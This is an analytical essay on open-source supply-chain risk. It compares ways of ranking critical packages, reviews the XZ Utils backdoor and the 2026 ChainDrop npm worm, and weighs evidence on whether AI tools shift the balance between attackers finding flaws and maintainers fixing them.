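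The Maintained score can be wrong in both directions. According to Nesbitt, the first six packages in the improvement ranking all have a Maintained score of zero and between 90,000 and 200,000 dependents each. He considers them finished rather than abandoned. A small library that does one job correctly may need no changes for 90 days, or for a year, and the check scores it the same as a library whose author has gone. He says the opposite error is becoming more common, because bots can keep a project looking busy when no human is reading the code. A finished package is not necessarily safe, though, because somebody still has the right to publish new versions of it.

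### Support programmes and a rival list

Tsakpinis and colleagues used their model to check the choices of three existing funding programmes. Tidelift divides subscription money among packages according to customer use, and the study counted only the packages Tidelift supports fully. The ecosyste.ms fund for Python, which Nesbitt's organisation runs with a partner, spreads donations across packages that are critical according to its dependency data. GitHub Sponsors lets individuals and companies fund developers they like. The study also scored the 730 packages with the highest PageRank, and Nesbitt later scored ecosyste.ms's longer list of critical packages.

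| List | Packages | Share of improvement impact | Share of regression impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own selection | 730 | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Highest PageRank | 730 | 69.7% | 84.6% |
| Ecosyste.ms critical list | 523 | about 64% | about 76% |
| GitHub Sponsors | 20,433 | 27.9% | 36.7% |
| Ecosyste.ms fund | 97 | 25.9% | 38.0% |
| Tidelift | 277 | 22.7% | 38.7% |

The 97 packages in the ecosyste.ms fund do about as well as the 20,433 linked to GitHub Sponsors. However, the GitHub Sponsors set includes any package whose repository owner has ever received a donation, possibly for other work. Sponsors also need someone to pay, and only about a third of the model's 730 packages link to a donation platform.

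The table is a poor guide to whether these programmes are doing their jobs. It shows how closely each programme's choices match the model's, so the model's own selection scores well by construction. The problem is clearest for Tidelift, which allocates money according to what paying companies run, including private software that never appears on PyPI. A package missing from the model's list may be what Tidelift's customers need. The researchers similarly say that different ways of allocating money serve different aims.

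Oddly, PageRank's row shows it beating the model on regression. This happens because most of the 730 packages on the model's list are neglected ones with almost no regression impact, while PageRank's list contains well-connected packages of all kinds. A list of the 730 packages with the greatest regression impact would, by definition, have done at least as well as PageRank's.

The PageRank list and the model's list have 425 packages in common, or 58% of each. Across the whole registry, the rank correlation between PageRank and modelled impact is only 0.17 for improvement and 0.28 for regression. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which a few very large values can dominate, is 0.87 for regression. The two measures probably agree on the packages with the largest values and disagree on the order of the rest. For a defender with money to protect only a few hundred packages, the overlap between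 the lists is a better guide than the rank correlations, which include hundreds of thousands of packages that hardly anyone needs to put in order. Tsakpinis and colleagues consider the rank correlations more relevant, since people use these measures to set priorities. The correlation of 0.31 between downloads and PageRank is also a poor guide for such a defender, because it too covers every package, including many with few real users, whose download counts mirrors can inflate.

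Nesbitt was pleased with the study and says he isn't a neutral reader of it. He ran the 523 packages on the ecosyste.ms critical list through the published model, and 333 of them were among the model's 730. For regression, the lists share 165 of 204. He describes the shares of 64% and 76% as within a few points of the optimum. That is fair for regression, which is six points below, but generous for improvement, which is 16 points below. Some shortfall was inevitable because his list has 207 fewer packages.

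He also calls two independent groups reaching heavily overlapping lists "more or less what validation looks like". That is partly right, since neither group knew of the other's test and a mistake in one team's code would probably have shown up. But both assumed that the dependents declared in public metadata show what matters, and if that assumption is wrong, both lists will be wrong. Ecosyste.ms has some data that could test it, a second graph linking 292 million code repositories to the packages they install. This graph includes code outside any registry, but not private code.

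### Important but little known

Some researchers look for very important packages that few people have heard of. Brown, Druskat and colleagues (2026) did this for science in *Biomedical open source software*. They started with the software named in 2.4 million biomedical papers, kept only packages from PyPI and two collections for the statistical language R, and added everything those packages depend on. The resulting network links papers to the software they mention, and that software to its dependencies. Nesbitt is a co-author, and the dependency data came from ecosyste.ms.

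The researchers scored each package with Katz centrality. Like PageRank, it gives a package credit from whatever points to it, but it doesn't divide a node's credit among everything that node points to. This let them give more weight to highly cited papers. They then plotted centrality against mentions. Packages high on both are the famous ones. Those with high centrality but fewer mentions than the typical package are the hidden ones, which the study calls "Nebraska" packages after a cartoon in which all modern infrastructure rests on a project that one person in Nebraska maintains without thanks.

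Of the PyPI packages in the network, 14.3% appear in no paper and are included only because other software depends on them. The figure is 11.3% for CRAN, the main R collection, and 4.7% for Bioconductor. Most of the hidden packages the study lists are libraries that do basic jobs for other packages.

But the choice of graph changes which hidden packages rank highest. The researchers calculated centrality three times, once treating all papers equally, once weighting them by citations, and once using only the largest connected part of the weighted network. Of the top 12 hidden packages in each version, the first two lists have none in common, while the second and third share eight. The results for famous packages hardly change, so the method is less stable for the hidden packages it was designed to find.

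Citations probably explain much of the difference. In the weighted version, a single very highly cited paper can raise the ranking of a package and its dependencies. The researchers don't know why most of the hidden packages come from PyPI in the weighted version but from R in the unweighted one.

Some packages were also misidentified. For two of the three top-ranked packages labelled as Python, the mentions referred almost entirely to genome-analysis programs that have the same names but are written in other languages. Brown and colleagues say this doesn't affect the centrality values, though misidentifying a package would presumably inflate the values of its dependencies. "Hidden" here means seldom cited in biomedical papers, so a general-purpose Python library can count as hidden even if it is famous among programmers.

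Batnag and Tapang (2026), in *Hidden structural risk in software trust networks*, also search whole registries for packages that are important to the ecosystem but not popular, which they call the equivalents of XZ Utils. The packages with the highest "bridge scores" are mainly machine-learning infrastructure on PyPI and small utility libraries on npm. They report that risk measures based on downloads miss both groups.

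This is close to the ecologists' idea of a keystone, with popularity in place of abundance. Just as the keystone idea depends on a good measure of abundance, this one depends on a good measure of popularity, and downloads are an unreliable one. The comparison with XZ Utils is also difficult to check, because that package reaches its users through Linux distributions rather than PyPI or npm. A high bridge score shows that a package resembles XZ Utils in two respects, but not that attackers prefer such packages.

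### Rankings from incomplete data

All of these scores assume that the graph is complete, but it never is. Niu and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability*. They built 1,620 artificial networks, each with 100 origins, which are components that depend on nothing and that everything else ultimately depends on. At the other end are outcomes, the things people care about. The researchers picked some outcomes at random and traced their dependencies backwards until none were left.

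Finding 90 of the 100 origins required 7.24% of the outcomes on average, while getting a reliable ranking of the links required 87.7%. A ranking counted as reliable if its correlation with the ranking in the complete network reached 0.90 and did not fall below that as more outcomes were added.

Tracing backwards from one outcome finds everything it depends on, but not the other outcomes that depend on the same things, and those are what make a link important. Similarly, a company that lists all the components in its own software can learn exactly what it relies on, but very little about which of those components the rest of the world relies on most. That may be enough for the company, but not for a government that wants to know what to protect for everybody.

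The figure of 7.24% looks optimistic for real software. When Niu and colleagues traced back from 283 of the 1,416 outcomes in Bioconductor, about 20%, they found only 48 of its 91 origins. In a network of scientific citations, they traced half of the 50 outcomes. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the truth for the links already found, but only 0.29 once the researchers included the links they had missed. They could not have told from the links they had found how much was missing.

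The outcomes missing from package registries are mostly private applications, and nobody knows whether these applications depend on the same components as the public packages.

### When something else can do the job

Niu and colleagues also compared how well the scores identified the most damaging links to cut. For each score, they took the top 5% of links and averaged the loss from cutting them one at a time. They then divided that average by the highest average possible for any set of the same number of links, so a perfect score would get 1.

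One candidate measure multiplies the number of origins above a link by the number of outcomes below it. A link in Bioconductor with four origins and 342 outcomes scores 1,368, although cutting it would cut off only 342 outcomes. The additive model of PyPI double counts in much the same way. Counting only the outcomes raised the result from 0.36 to 0.72 in one family of artificial networks and from 0.21 to 0.94 in the citation network. It made little difference in Bioconductor, where the two results were 0.98 and 0.996.

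Those results assume strict dependence. The order of the scores changed when inputs could stand in for one another. In one family of networks, counting outcomes scored 0.99 under strict dependence but 0.74 when components could survive until half their inputs were gone. In the second case, counting the direct dependents of the component at the end of the link did better, at 0.81.

The contrast was starker in a map of river channels, under the rule that one surviving input is enough. Counting outcomes scored 0.10, while betweenness, which counts how many of the shortest routes in the network pass through a link, scored 0.74. Under that rule, a link matters if it is the only way through, and a count of everything downstream doesn't measure that.

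Choosing the right score for software therefore depends on knowing which packages have substitutes, and registries rarely record this. Brown and colleagues note that Debian, a version of Linux, lets a package declare that either of two others can satisfy a dependency, but that few package managers have this feature. A ranking computed from ordinary manifests therefore treats a library with five good substitutes as no easier to replace than one with none.

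## People and publishing accounts as points of failure

Those rankings score packages one at a time, and apart from the maintenance model they use no information about the people behind the packages. They therefore miss that one person often controls many packages. If someone publishes 100 packages, each with a reach of 100 and no dependents in common, none of them would rank highly, but an attacker who took over that person's account could affect 10,000 other packages at once.

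Counting packages can also make a project look more exposed than it is. Zimmermann and colleagues note that some developers split their work into many tiny packages that they alone publish. A program that uses 50 packages from one such developer depends on only one publishing account for all of them.

### Maintainer reach

Zimmermann and colleagues define an account's maintainer reach as the combined reach of all the packages it can publish:

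MR(m) = the union of PR(p) over every package p that m can publish

where

- MR(m) is the set of packages that maintainer m could affect, and the size of this set is the maintainer reach as a number;
- PR(p) is the reach of package p.

Maintainer reach counts each dependent package once. If an account publishes one package that D, E and F depend on and another that E, F and G depend on, its maintainer reach is four. A maintainer's own packages count only if they depend on one another, so a person with 100 packages that have no dependents has a maintainer reach of zero.

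npm keeps publishing rights separate from the right to change a package's source code, which usually sits on another site such as GitHub. People who can change the code but can't publish it aren't counted, so the researchers treat their results as a lower bound on the danger. An account also isn't always one person. One of the accounts with the most packages was probably a username that several developers at Microsoft shared.

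npm had 199,327 maintainers in the 2018 data. Most published only a few packages, but 391 could each affect more than 10,000 others, which is nearly twice the reach of event-stream. In 2015 only 59 could. Part of the increase is simply growth, because a fixed threshold of 10,000 is easier to pass in a bigger registry.

The researchers also measured how many packages several maintainers could reach together. They started with the maintainer who reached the most packages, then repeatedly added whoever reached the most packages not yet covered. The first 20 maintainers reached more than half of npm, and adding more made little difference because their reaches overlapped heavily. Finding the group of 20 with the greatest reach would take too much computation, so another group might reach even more.

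Installing an average npm package in 2018 meant trusting about 40 maintainers. The 10,000 most popular packages relied on an average of 20, but 643 of those packages relied on more than 100 each.

One remedy would be to vet the most influential maintainers by confirming who they are, teaching them basic security and checking that their accounts have strong protection. In a simulation, vetting about 140 maintainers halved the average number of unvetted maintainers that a package relies on, and vetting about 600 cut it to below five. Halving the average number of unvetted packages that a package relies on required vetting 300 packages, which need checking again with every release.

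Zimmermann and colleagues describe this result as "halving the risk", which is generous. It assumes that nobody compromises a vetted account, although they warn that attackers can steal the tokens used in two-factor authentication. The average package would also still rely on about 20 unvetted people, and an attacker needs to compromise only one of them. But 140 people is few enough for a registry to contact individually.

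### Packages with a single maintainer

*Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* found that 311 of the 730 PyPI packages with the highest modelled impact (42.6%) have a single maintainer. The study counted maintainers by who owns each package's GitHub repository, with one maintainer for an individual owner and every associated member for an organisation. It did not count PyPI accounts with publishing rights.

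This method can be wrong in both directions. An individual's repository may have several regular helpers, some of whom can publish, while an organisation with 50 members may leave a package to one of them. The other 419 packages average about 75 people each, which is a believable size for an organisation but not a believable number of people who can publish a package. In 2018, the 5,000 most popular npm packages had an average of 2.83 accounts with publishing rights.

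The choice of packages probably raises the figure too. The model favours packages that many others depend on and that have had little recent activity, and neglected packages probably belong to individuals more often than active ones do. By the same count, 23.7% of the packages that the ecosyste.ms fund supports have a single maintainer, as do 36.5% of Tidelift's.

Researchers also use the truck factor to measure a project's reliance on a few people. It is the number of developers who would have to leave before the project was in serious trouble. *Modeling interconnected social and technical risks in open source software ecosystems* (Schueller and Wachs, 2024) cites a study of 133 popular GitHub projects, nearly two-thirds of which had a truck factor of two or less.

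Having more maintainers makes a package less likely to be abandoned, but each extra account with publishing rights is another one an attacker could steal. The number of maintainers therefore can't serve as a general risk score.

### When a developer leaves

Schueller and Wachs built a model that combines dependencies with the people who do the work. They applied it to the libraries of the programming language Rust, using the dependencies on 1 January 2022 and the commits (recorded changes to the code) from the year before. A library's chance of failing is

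F = 1 − √c × √d

where

- F is the probability that the library fails;
- c is the share of its commits made by developers who are still active;
- d is the share of its direct dependencies that still work.

If a library keeps half of its contributors and two-thirds of its dependencies, F is 1 − √(1/2 × 2/3), or about 42%. Because the formula multiplies the two fractions, a library that loses all its contributors fails for certain, even if it keeps all its dependencies.

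A simulation starts with every library working and removes one developer. It recalculates each library's chance of failing, uses those results to update the chances for the libraries that depend on it, and repeats until the chances stop changing. This took about 20 rounds for Rust.

Schueller and Wachs illustrate this with four libraries, A to D. B and C depend only on A, and D depends on B and C. The developer who made all the commits to A and a quarter of those to B then leaves.

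- In the first round, A fails completely. B's chance of working drops to √0.75, or 87%, and C and D are unaffected.
- In the second, B and C fail because their only dependency is gone, and D's chance of working drops to 97%.
- In the third, D fails too.

The developer never worked on C or D.

The researchers removed each Rust developer in turn, weighted the damage by each library's downloads, and added up the results to get the total risk. Ten developers accounted for 43% of it. To rank the libraries, the researchers repeated the calculation once for each library, with that library unable to fail, and recorded how much the total risk fell.

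They then compared this ranking with simpler ones for the 1,000 Rust libraries with the most dependents. The rank correlation was 0.54 with transitive dependents, 0.56 with direct dependents, and 0.42 with GitHub stars. Several libraries in the model's top ten were outside the top 100 by transitive dependents. This suggests that counting dependents misses something, but not everything it misses is about people, because the model's scores also depend on downloads.

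#### Where to put extra developers

Schueller and Wachs also tested where a donor should place extra developers. They added one developer to each of the top libraries in a ranking, assuming each would make about one commit per weekday, and measured how much the total risk fell. The table comes from the 2022 preprint of their paper. Each figure is the average reduction over all programmes up to the given size, so the reduction at the full size would be larger.

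| How the donor chooses libraries | Up to 1 developer | Up to 10 | Up to 100 | Up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own ranking | 2.4% | 14.8% | 45.3% | 84.9% |
| Downloads | 1.0% | 6.5% | 43.7% | 83.4% |
| Transitive dependents | 1.1% | 11.2% | 28.0% | 66.3% |
| GitHub stars | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 26.2% |
| Age of the library | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% | 15.7% |
| Random choice | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

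The model's own ranking was bound to do well, since the same model is used to score the rankings. Ranking by downloads does almost as well from about 100 developers upwards, partly because the model weights risk by downloads. The clearest result is that stars are a bad guide, since a donor who supported the 100 most-starred libraries would achieve very little, at least in this model.

The simulated help is also limited, because in the equation an extra developer's work makes up for failing dependencies but doesn't replace people who leave. A library whose only contributor leaves therefore still fails, even if the donor has placed a developer there.

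#### Limits of the model

The model underestimates the risk of failure in some cases and overestimates it in others. It averages over a library's dependencies, so losing one of ten gives only a 5% chance of failure, whereas a missing package would normally break everything that needs it. A library that nobody worked on in 2021 counts as fully staffed, because it has no contributors to lose. But in the model, a small finished library is certain to fail if the one person who worked on it that year leaves.

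Schueller and Wachs say the main shortcoming of their work is that they haven't tested the rankings against real departures, because it is hard to tell a sudden departure from a planned handover or to measure the harm afterwards. They do mention one natural test, in the summer of 2020, when Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, laid off many of Rust's core developers at once. Rust seems to have coped well. That is only one case, but it suggests that people sometimes keep contributing after a change of employer, or that others step in.

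The model also covers only departures, not compromised accounts. The loss from a departure depends on how much of the work the developer did, but the harm an attacker can do with a stolen account depends on whether it can publish. A developer who made 1% of the commits may have the same publishing rights as the one who made the rest.

### XZ Utils

The attacker who took over XZ Utils from its overstretched maintainer apparently used an assumed name. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine had become slow and traced this to a backdoor in XZ Utils. The affected versions had not yet reached the stable releases of the major Linux distributions.

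The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The version its developers publish doesn't use XZ Utils, but some Linux distributions had modified it to use another library, which in turn used XZ Utils. A dependency graph built from what the OpenSSH project declares would therefore have missed the connection.

A graph of all the packages in one of those distributions would have included the connection, and XZ Utils would probably have ranked high in it. But it would have contained nothing about the people involved, so XZ Utils would have looked the same as an equally central package with a dozen paid maintainers.

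Adding a count of maintainers would have helped only before the attacker joined, when one overworked maintainer was running the project alone. The best time to offer help was also then, before the attacker offered it. Once the attacker joined, the project had two maintainers and someone active again, so measures that reward recent activity or a larger team, including the model of Schueller and Wachs, would have rated it as healthier.

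Confirming maintainers' identities, as Zimmermann and colleagues suggest, might have exposed the attacker, but an exhausted volunteer would have had to demand proof of identity from the only person offering to share the work.

### ChainDrop and the earlier npm worms

The XZ Utils attack took years and targeted one project, but attackers who steal publishing rights can move much faster. SiliconANGLE's *Massive npm hack poisons 18 packages with billions of downloads* (2025) reported that attackers took over one maintainer's account in September 2025 and put malware into 18 packages, which together had more than 2.6 billion downloads a week.

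A worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm later that month, and a new version followed in November. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that in May 2026 people claiming links to the group behind the worm published its source code and invited others to adapt it. Expel's *ChainDrop* reports that a wave of attacks that month hit packages from several software organisations, including the AI company Mistral.

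The GitHub account breach and the npm worm reported in early August 2026 were part of one attack, which researchers named ChainDrop. Muncaster reports that it started on 4 August with the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a popular library for storing data. The same person maintained several other packages, two of which had more than 550 million downloads a month each. The worm came from the same family as the May wave but started with a different maintainer and different packages, so a list of the components hit in May would not have predicted where it began.

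#### How it spread

When a credential stolen from an infected machine allowed publishing on npm, the worm used it to release malicious versions of packages the credential's owner controlled. Microsoft identified affected packages from many otherwise unrelated publishers.

Dependencies delivered the malicious versions to developers' machines, but the worm spread from package to package through publishing rights. If a developer installed keyv for a hobby project on a laptop that also held their employer's publishing credentials, the worm could alter the employer's packages, even if none of them used keyv. Conversely, a package that depends on keyv could remain untouched if its publishers' credentials stayed safe, though anyone installing it might still receive a malicious copy of keyv.

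Predicting this spread would require knowing which packages have been installed on every machine that holds publishing credentials. A registry records which accounts can publish which packages, but not what the account owners have installed on their laptops.

#### How many packages it hit

Published counts range from about 400 to more than 2,200, mainly because some are totals of packages and others are totals of versions. A worm can publish several malicious versions of the same package.

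Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 packages and 2,212 versions on 4 August, less than four hours into the attack and while the total was still rising. Microsoft and Sweden's national cybersecurity team, in CERT-SE's *Ny skadlig kod sprids genom JavaScript ekosystemet* (2026), both reported more than 400 packages. The security company Aikido found at least 868 packages across more than 1,380 versions, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages*. The 1,300 "packages" in TechRadar's headline are therefore versions. Singapore's cybersecurity agency correctly refers to over 1,300 package versions in *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)*.

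Likhith found about half as many packages as Aikido but 60% more versions. Growth during the attack could explain why Aikido found more packages but not why it found fewer versions, so the two probably used different methods. The worm hit at least 400 packages and probably about 800.

The number of compromised packages is a poor measure of how many people were exposed. Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* attributes two billion monthly downloads to the ten or so core packages where the attack began. The hundreds of others can't have added much to that total. They mattered more because they gave the worm new machines to steal credentials from.

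#### What it means for lists of packages

A ranking by downloads would have put several of the first packages near the top, but as separate entries, so a defender working down the list might have secured some and left others for later. Reviewing the code of one would not have protected the rest, because the weak point was their shared maintainer's account. The simulation of npm defences described earlier has the same limitation, because its attacker compromises one package at a time.

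The packages hit later are harder to catch with a list. Some were associated with companies such as Deliveroo, the food delivery service, and the software maker Qlik. Few public packages are likely to depend on these packages, so a ranking by reach would probably put them near the bottom. But they may be important inside those companies, and each gave the worm another chance to spread.

npm has the data to rank accounts by maintainer reach, and such a ranking would have grouped the first packages together. But it would have missed part of the risk, because the attack began with a GitHub account, and such an account controls more than publishing rights on npm.

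Defences that don't depend on choosing the right packages are therefore worth having. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes changes that GitHub, which owns npm, had made over the previous few months to disrupt such attacks and limit the damage. The post appeared a week before ChainDrop, so the changes evidently weren't enough to stop it, though the attack might have been worse without them.

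Microsoft recommends setting npm to install only releases that have reached a minimum age. Likhith's team documented hundreds of ChainDrop's malicious packages within four hours, so even a one-day delay would have given most users time to avoid them.

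## What AI-enabled attackers change: the argument and its premises

The attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor spent two years winning over a single maintainer. Few people have that much patience or skill, and a common worry about AI is that attackers will soon need much less of either. Spelled out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A few components support so much other software that compromising one of them would do enormous harm.
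2. AI makes it cheaper to find flaws in software and to deceive the people who maintain it.
3. Attackers will use this advantage against the components that matter most.
4. Defenders can't repair software as quickly as attackers can find ways into it.
5. Large cascades will therefore become more likely.

Three official bodies presented much of this argument in 2026: the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*; the International Monetary Fund (IMF), in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks*; and the US National Academies, which advise on science and engineering, in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*. All three expect attackers to have the advantage at first, but the evidence is much better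 for some steps of the argument than for others.

### Shared exposure

The npm studies described earlier support the idea that compromising a few components could cause most of the damage. In those studies, the worst single failure would affect between a fifth and a third of the packages counted. The ESRB describes a similar concentration in finance, where banks often run the same or very similar technology and rely on a few companies for cloud computing, cybersecurity and AI. Attackers who found a flaw in a product that many banks use could break into many of them at about the same time. A flaw in an open-source library could have the same effect, and the damage would depend on how many banks use it.

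This is mostly a risk of common-cause failure, since attackers could get into ten banks through the same product without any bank harming another. A cascade would come afterwards, if the affected banks stopped making payments that others were counting on. The ESRB thinks payment and settlement systems are particularly vulnerable because they are hard to replace. In a longer IMF paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) also trace the danger to shared infrastructure and common service providers.

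Regulators can see only part of this exposure. An EU law called DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that these registers may miss dependencies further down the chain, including open-source components. Some firms don't have to keep a register.

An attack in September 2025 gives some idea of how quickly a shared component can expose people. Attackers compromised two popular npm packages, debug and chalk, and within two hours this had affected roughly one in ten cloud environments. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* cites this figure from the security company Wiz.

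All of this would be true without AI. Dependencies were about as concentrated in 2018 as they are now, so if AI makes large cascades more likely, it must do so by changing how people attack and defend the same components.

### Finding flaws

AI has almost certainly made flaws easier to find. By the morning of 14 November, the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 new entries for 2026 in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of software flaws, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025 (Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 a day earlier. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

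Microsoft's monthly count of security advisories rose even more abruptly, from about 100 before June 2026 to 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Hinton (2026) reports these counts from Talos, the security research unit of the network company Cisco, in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

The catalogue only includes flaws that somebody reported, so it mainly shows what defenders and independent researchers are finding. Attackers usually keep quiet about their discoveries, but they can use similar tools, and tests suggest these tools would help them. The ESRB cites a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, designed by the UK's AI Security Institute, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average, and the best models of mid-2026 could complete every step. The ESRB acknowledges that there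 is little data on how such models perform in real attacks.

In May 2026, the IMF was somewhat reassured that the strongest models weren't widely available and that specialised financial software, whose code is private, is harder to attack than open-source software. It expected both protections to erode quickly. The second never applied to npm or PyPI packages, because anyone can read their code. By November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reported that different people were increasingly finding the same flaws independently, and that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

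### Deceiving maintainers

There is much less evidence that AI has made it easier to deceive maintainers. AWS links four npm compromises to one North Korean group, with medium confidence. They hit the little-used package typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk that September, and axios, which has more than 100 million downloads a week, in March 2026. In the last three, the attackers tricked a trusted maintainer into giving them access and then published a malicious update.

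AWS warns that attackers can now use AI to produce well-written code with convincing documentation, a plausible project history and even invented maintainers, though it does not say that the group used AI in any of these attacks. Reviewers used to catch many malicious packages because of broken English or obviously copied code, and those clues are disappearing. The warning is good evidence of what attackers could do, but the post gives no figures on how often they have done it.

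If AI does help attackers, it could matter most for slow deceptions like the one at XZ Utils. One person can probably befriend only a few maintainers at a time, but with AI might run dozens of helpful false identities for months. AWS already sees attackers publish useful packages and maintain them properly for weeks or months before adding anything malicious. False identities run by AI would make it easier to fake recent activity and a growing team, which many rankings treat as signs of health. A package's position in the dependency graph is harder for an attacker to change, because other developers have to choose to depend on it.

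### Which components attackers choose

The AWS post gives some support to the idea that attackers target important components. It describes the North Korean group's approach as compromising a few very popular packages to get potential access to thousands of organisations, which is far more efficient than attacking them one by one. The little-used typo-crypto was an exception, which AWS thinks the group attacked for practice.

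However, a package's popularity differs from its importance in a dependency graph. None of the public accounts of event-stream, XZ Utils, ChainDrop or these four compromises shows attackers choosing their targets from a dependency graph. The XZ Utils attacker came closest, by exploiting the indirect link between XZ Utils and OpenSSH. That attacker evidently understood one dependency chain very well, which is different from ranking a whole registry and attacking the highest-ranked packages first.

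Attackers may have used dependency graphs without leaving a trace. They could have built them for years, because package manifests are public, and academics had mapped all of npm by 2018. But a download count is much easier to look up, and the most downloaded packages usually have many dependents anyway. Attackers' main limit was probably finding a maintainer they could fool or a flaw they could use. If AI makes that easier, they can be more selective about targets, and dependency graphs may become more useful to them.

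Most attacks on known flaws don't follow this pattern. In the VulnCheck report *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) identified 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have exploited in the first half of 2026. A third were in website management systems, mostly in WordPress add-ons. Attackers can reach such software directly over the internet, and few other programs depend on a WordPress add-on. Equipment at the edge of company networks was another frequent target.

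The same report found that attackers were quicker to exploit flaws in security products, developer tools and software for managing large numbers of devices. Garrity thinks this is because companies install these products widely and give them extensive access. That sounds more like attackers choosing important components. But, like the CrowdStrike program, many of these products would not appear in a package registry.

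### Repair and Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing provides the best public data on whether repairs are keeping up with the discovery of software flaws. Anthropic started it in April 2026, giving selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released generally, to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects and reports the flaws it finds to their maintainers.

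The November figures below come from a dashboard where Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message by Coopersmith (2026) to a security mailing list.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
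| Flaws fixed, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog of unfixed flaws tripled. On average, maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month while Anthropic reported about 650.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of fixes, based on Anthropic's public ledger, which has one entry for each finding. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the 7,349 entries. Removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings left 5,276. The ledger listed 217 of these as fixed, maintainers had received reports of another 4,866, and Anthropic had yet to report the remaining 193. The 4,866 are 92% of the 5,276, not almost 13% as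 Poireault writes. They are 13% of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had flagged.

The ledger and the dashboard give the same number of flaws reported by Anthropic, but one implies that maintainers had fixed 4% of them and the other implies 12%. This may be partly because ledger entries don't identify the flaw until the deadline for keeping it private has passed. By either figure, the large majority had no known fix.

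#### What the backlog includes

Some reports in the backlog don't describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, and says these may include false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had looked at 34 by early November. He rejected 19 of them, rated six as low severity and was still assessing nine. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that were already known or that maintainers don't intend to fix.

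The figures also leave out many successful fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's public record doesn't include the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco have fixed in their own products.

VulnCheck also seems to have misread the rise in duplicates from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. It took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own.

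Real flaws are still waiting for somebody to check them and for somebody, often a volunteer, to fix them. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step, and its models had flagged about six times as many possible flaws as the outside firms had reviewed. Even a flood of honest reports could increase the risk of compromise, because a tired maintainer is an easier target for a stranger who offers to help, as the XZ Utils case showed.

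#### How much time defenders have

The National Academies argue that repair is harder to speed up than attack. AI can shorten much of an attacker's work, such as searching for flaws and writing deceptive messages, but installing a fix often requires several teams to coordinate and take care not to break anything. The November outages showed how hurried repairs can go wrong.

Defenders have relied on the delay between the announcement of a flaw and the first working attack. The ESRB warns that this delay could shrink from weeks to hours, partly because AI can work out the flaw from its published fix. The actual change in 2026 was smaller. Garrity found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in earlier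 years.

A median can hide the flaws that matter most, though. Attackers exploited 23% of the 495 flaws on or before the day of publication, which left no delay to shrink. That share was down from 29% in 2025, so it isn't evidence that the delay has collapsed either.

Anthropic has responded by giving maintainers less time. From January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45 days. It makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. Its reasoning is that other people will soon discover the same flaws, so they aren't worth keeping secret for long, and that models can now help write the fixes.

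A maintainer may well manage a fix in 30 days with that help. But if the package is deep in the dependency graph, the projects that depend on it also have to adopt the fix, and many of those that must do so by hand don't.

### AI on the defenders' side

AI could also remove flaws before attackers find them. In October 2026, Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found.

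Testing a program checks only the inputs someone tries, whereas a proof covers every input within stated limits. One library has a proof that certain test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such proofs used to take a huge amount of work. The best-known example, for the core of an operating system called seL4, took 20 person-years.

The number 123 is tiny beside the millions of packages in public registries, but securing even a few hundred well-chosen packages can protect many others. How much the proofs help therefore depends on which libraries they cover, and each proof guarantees only the properties it states.

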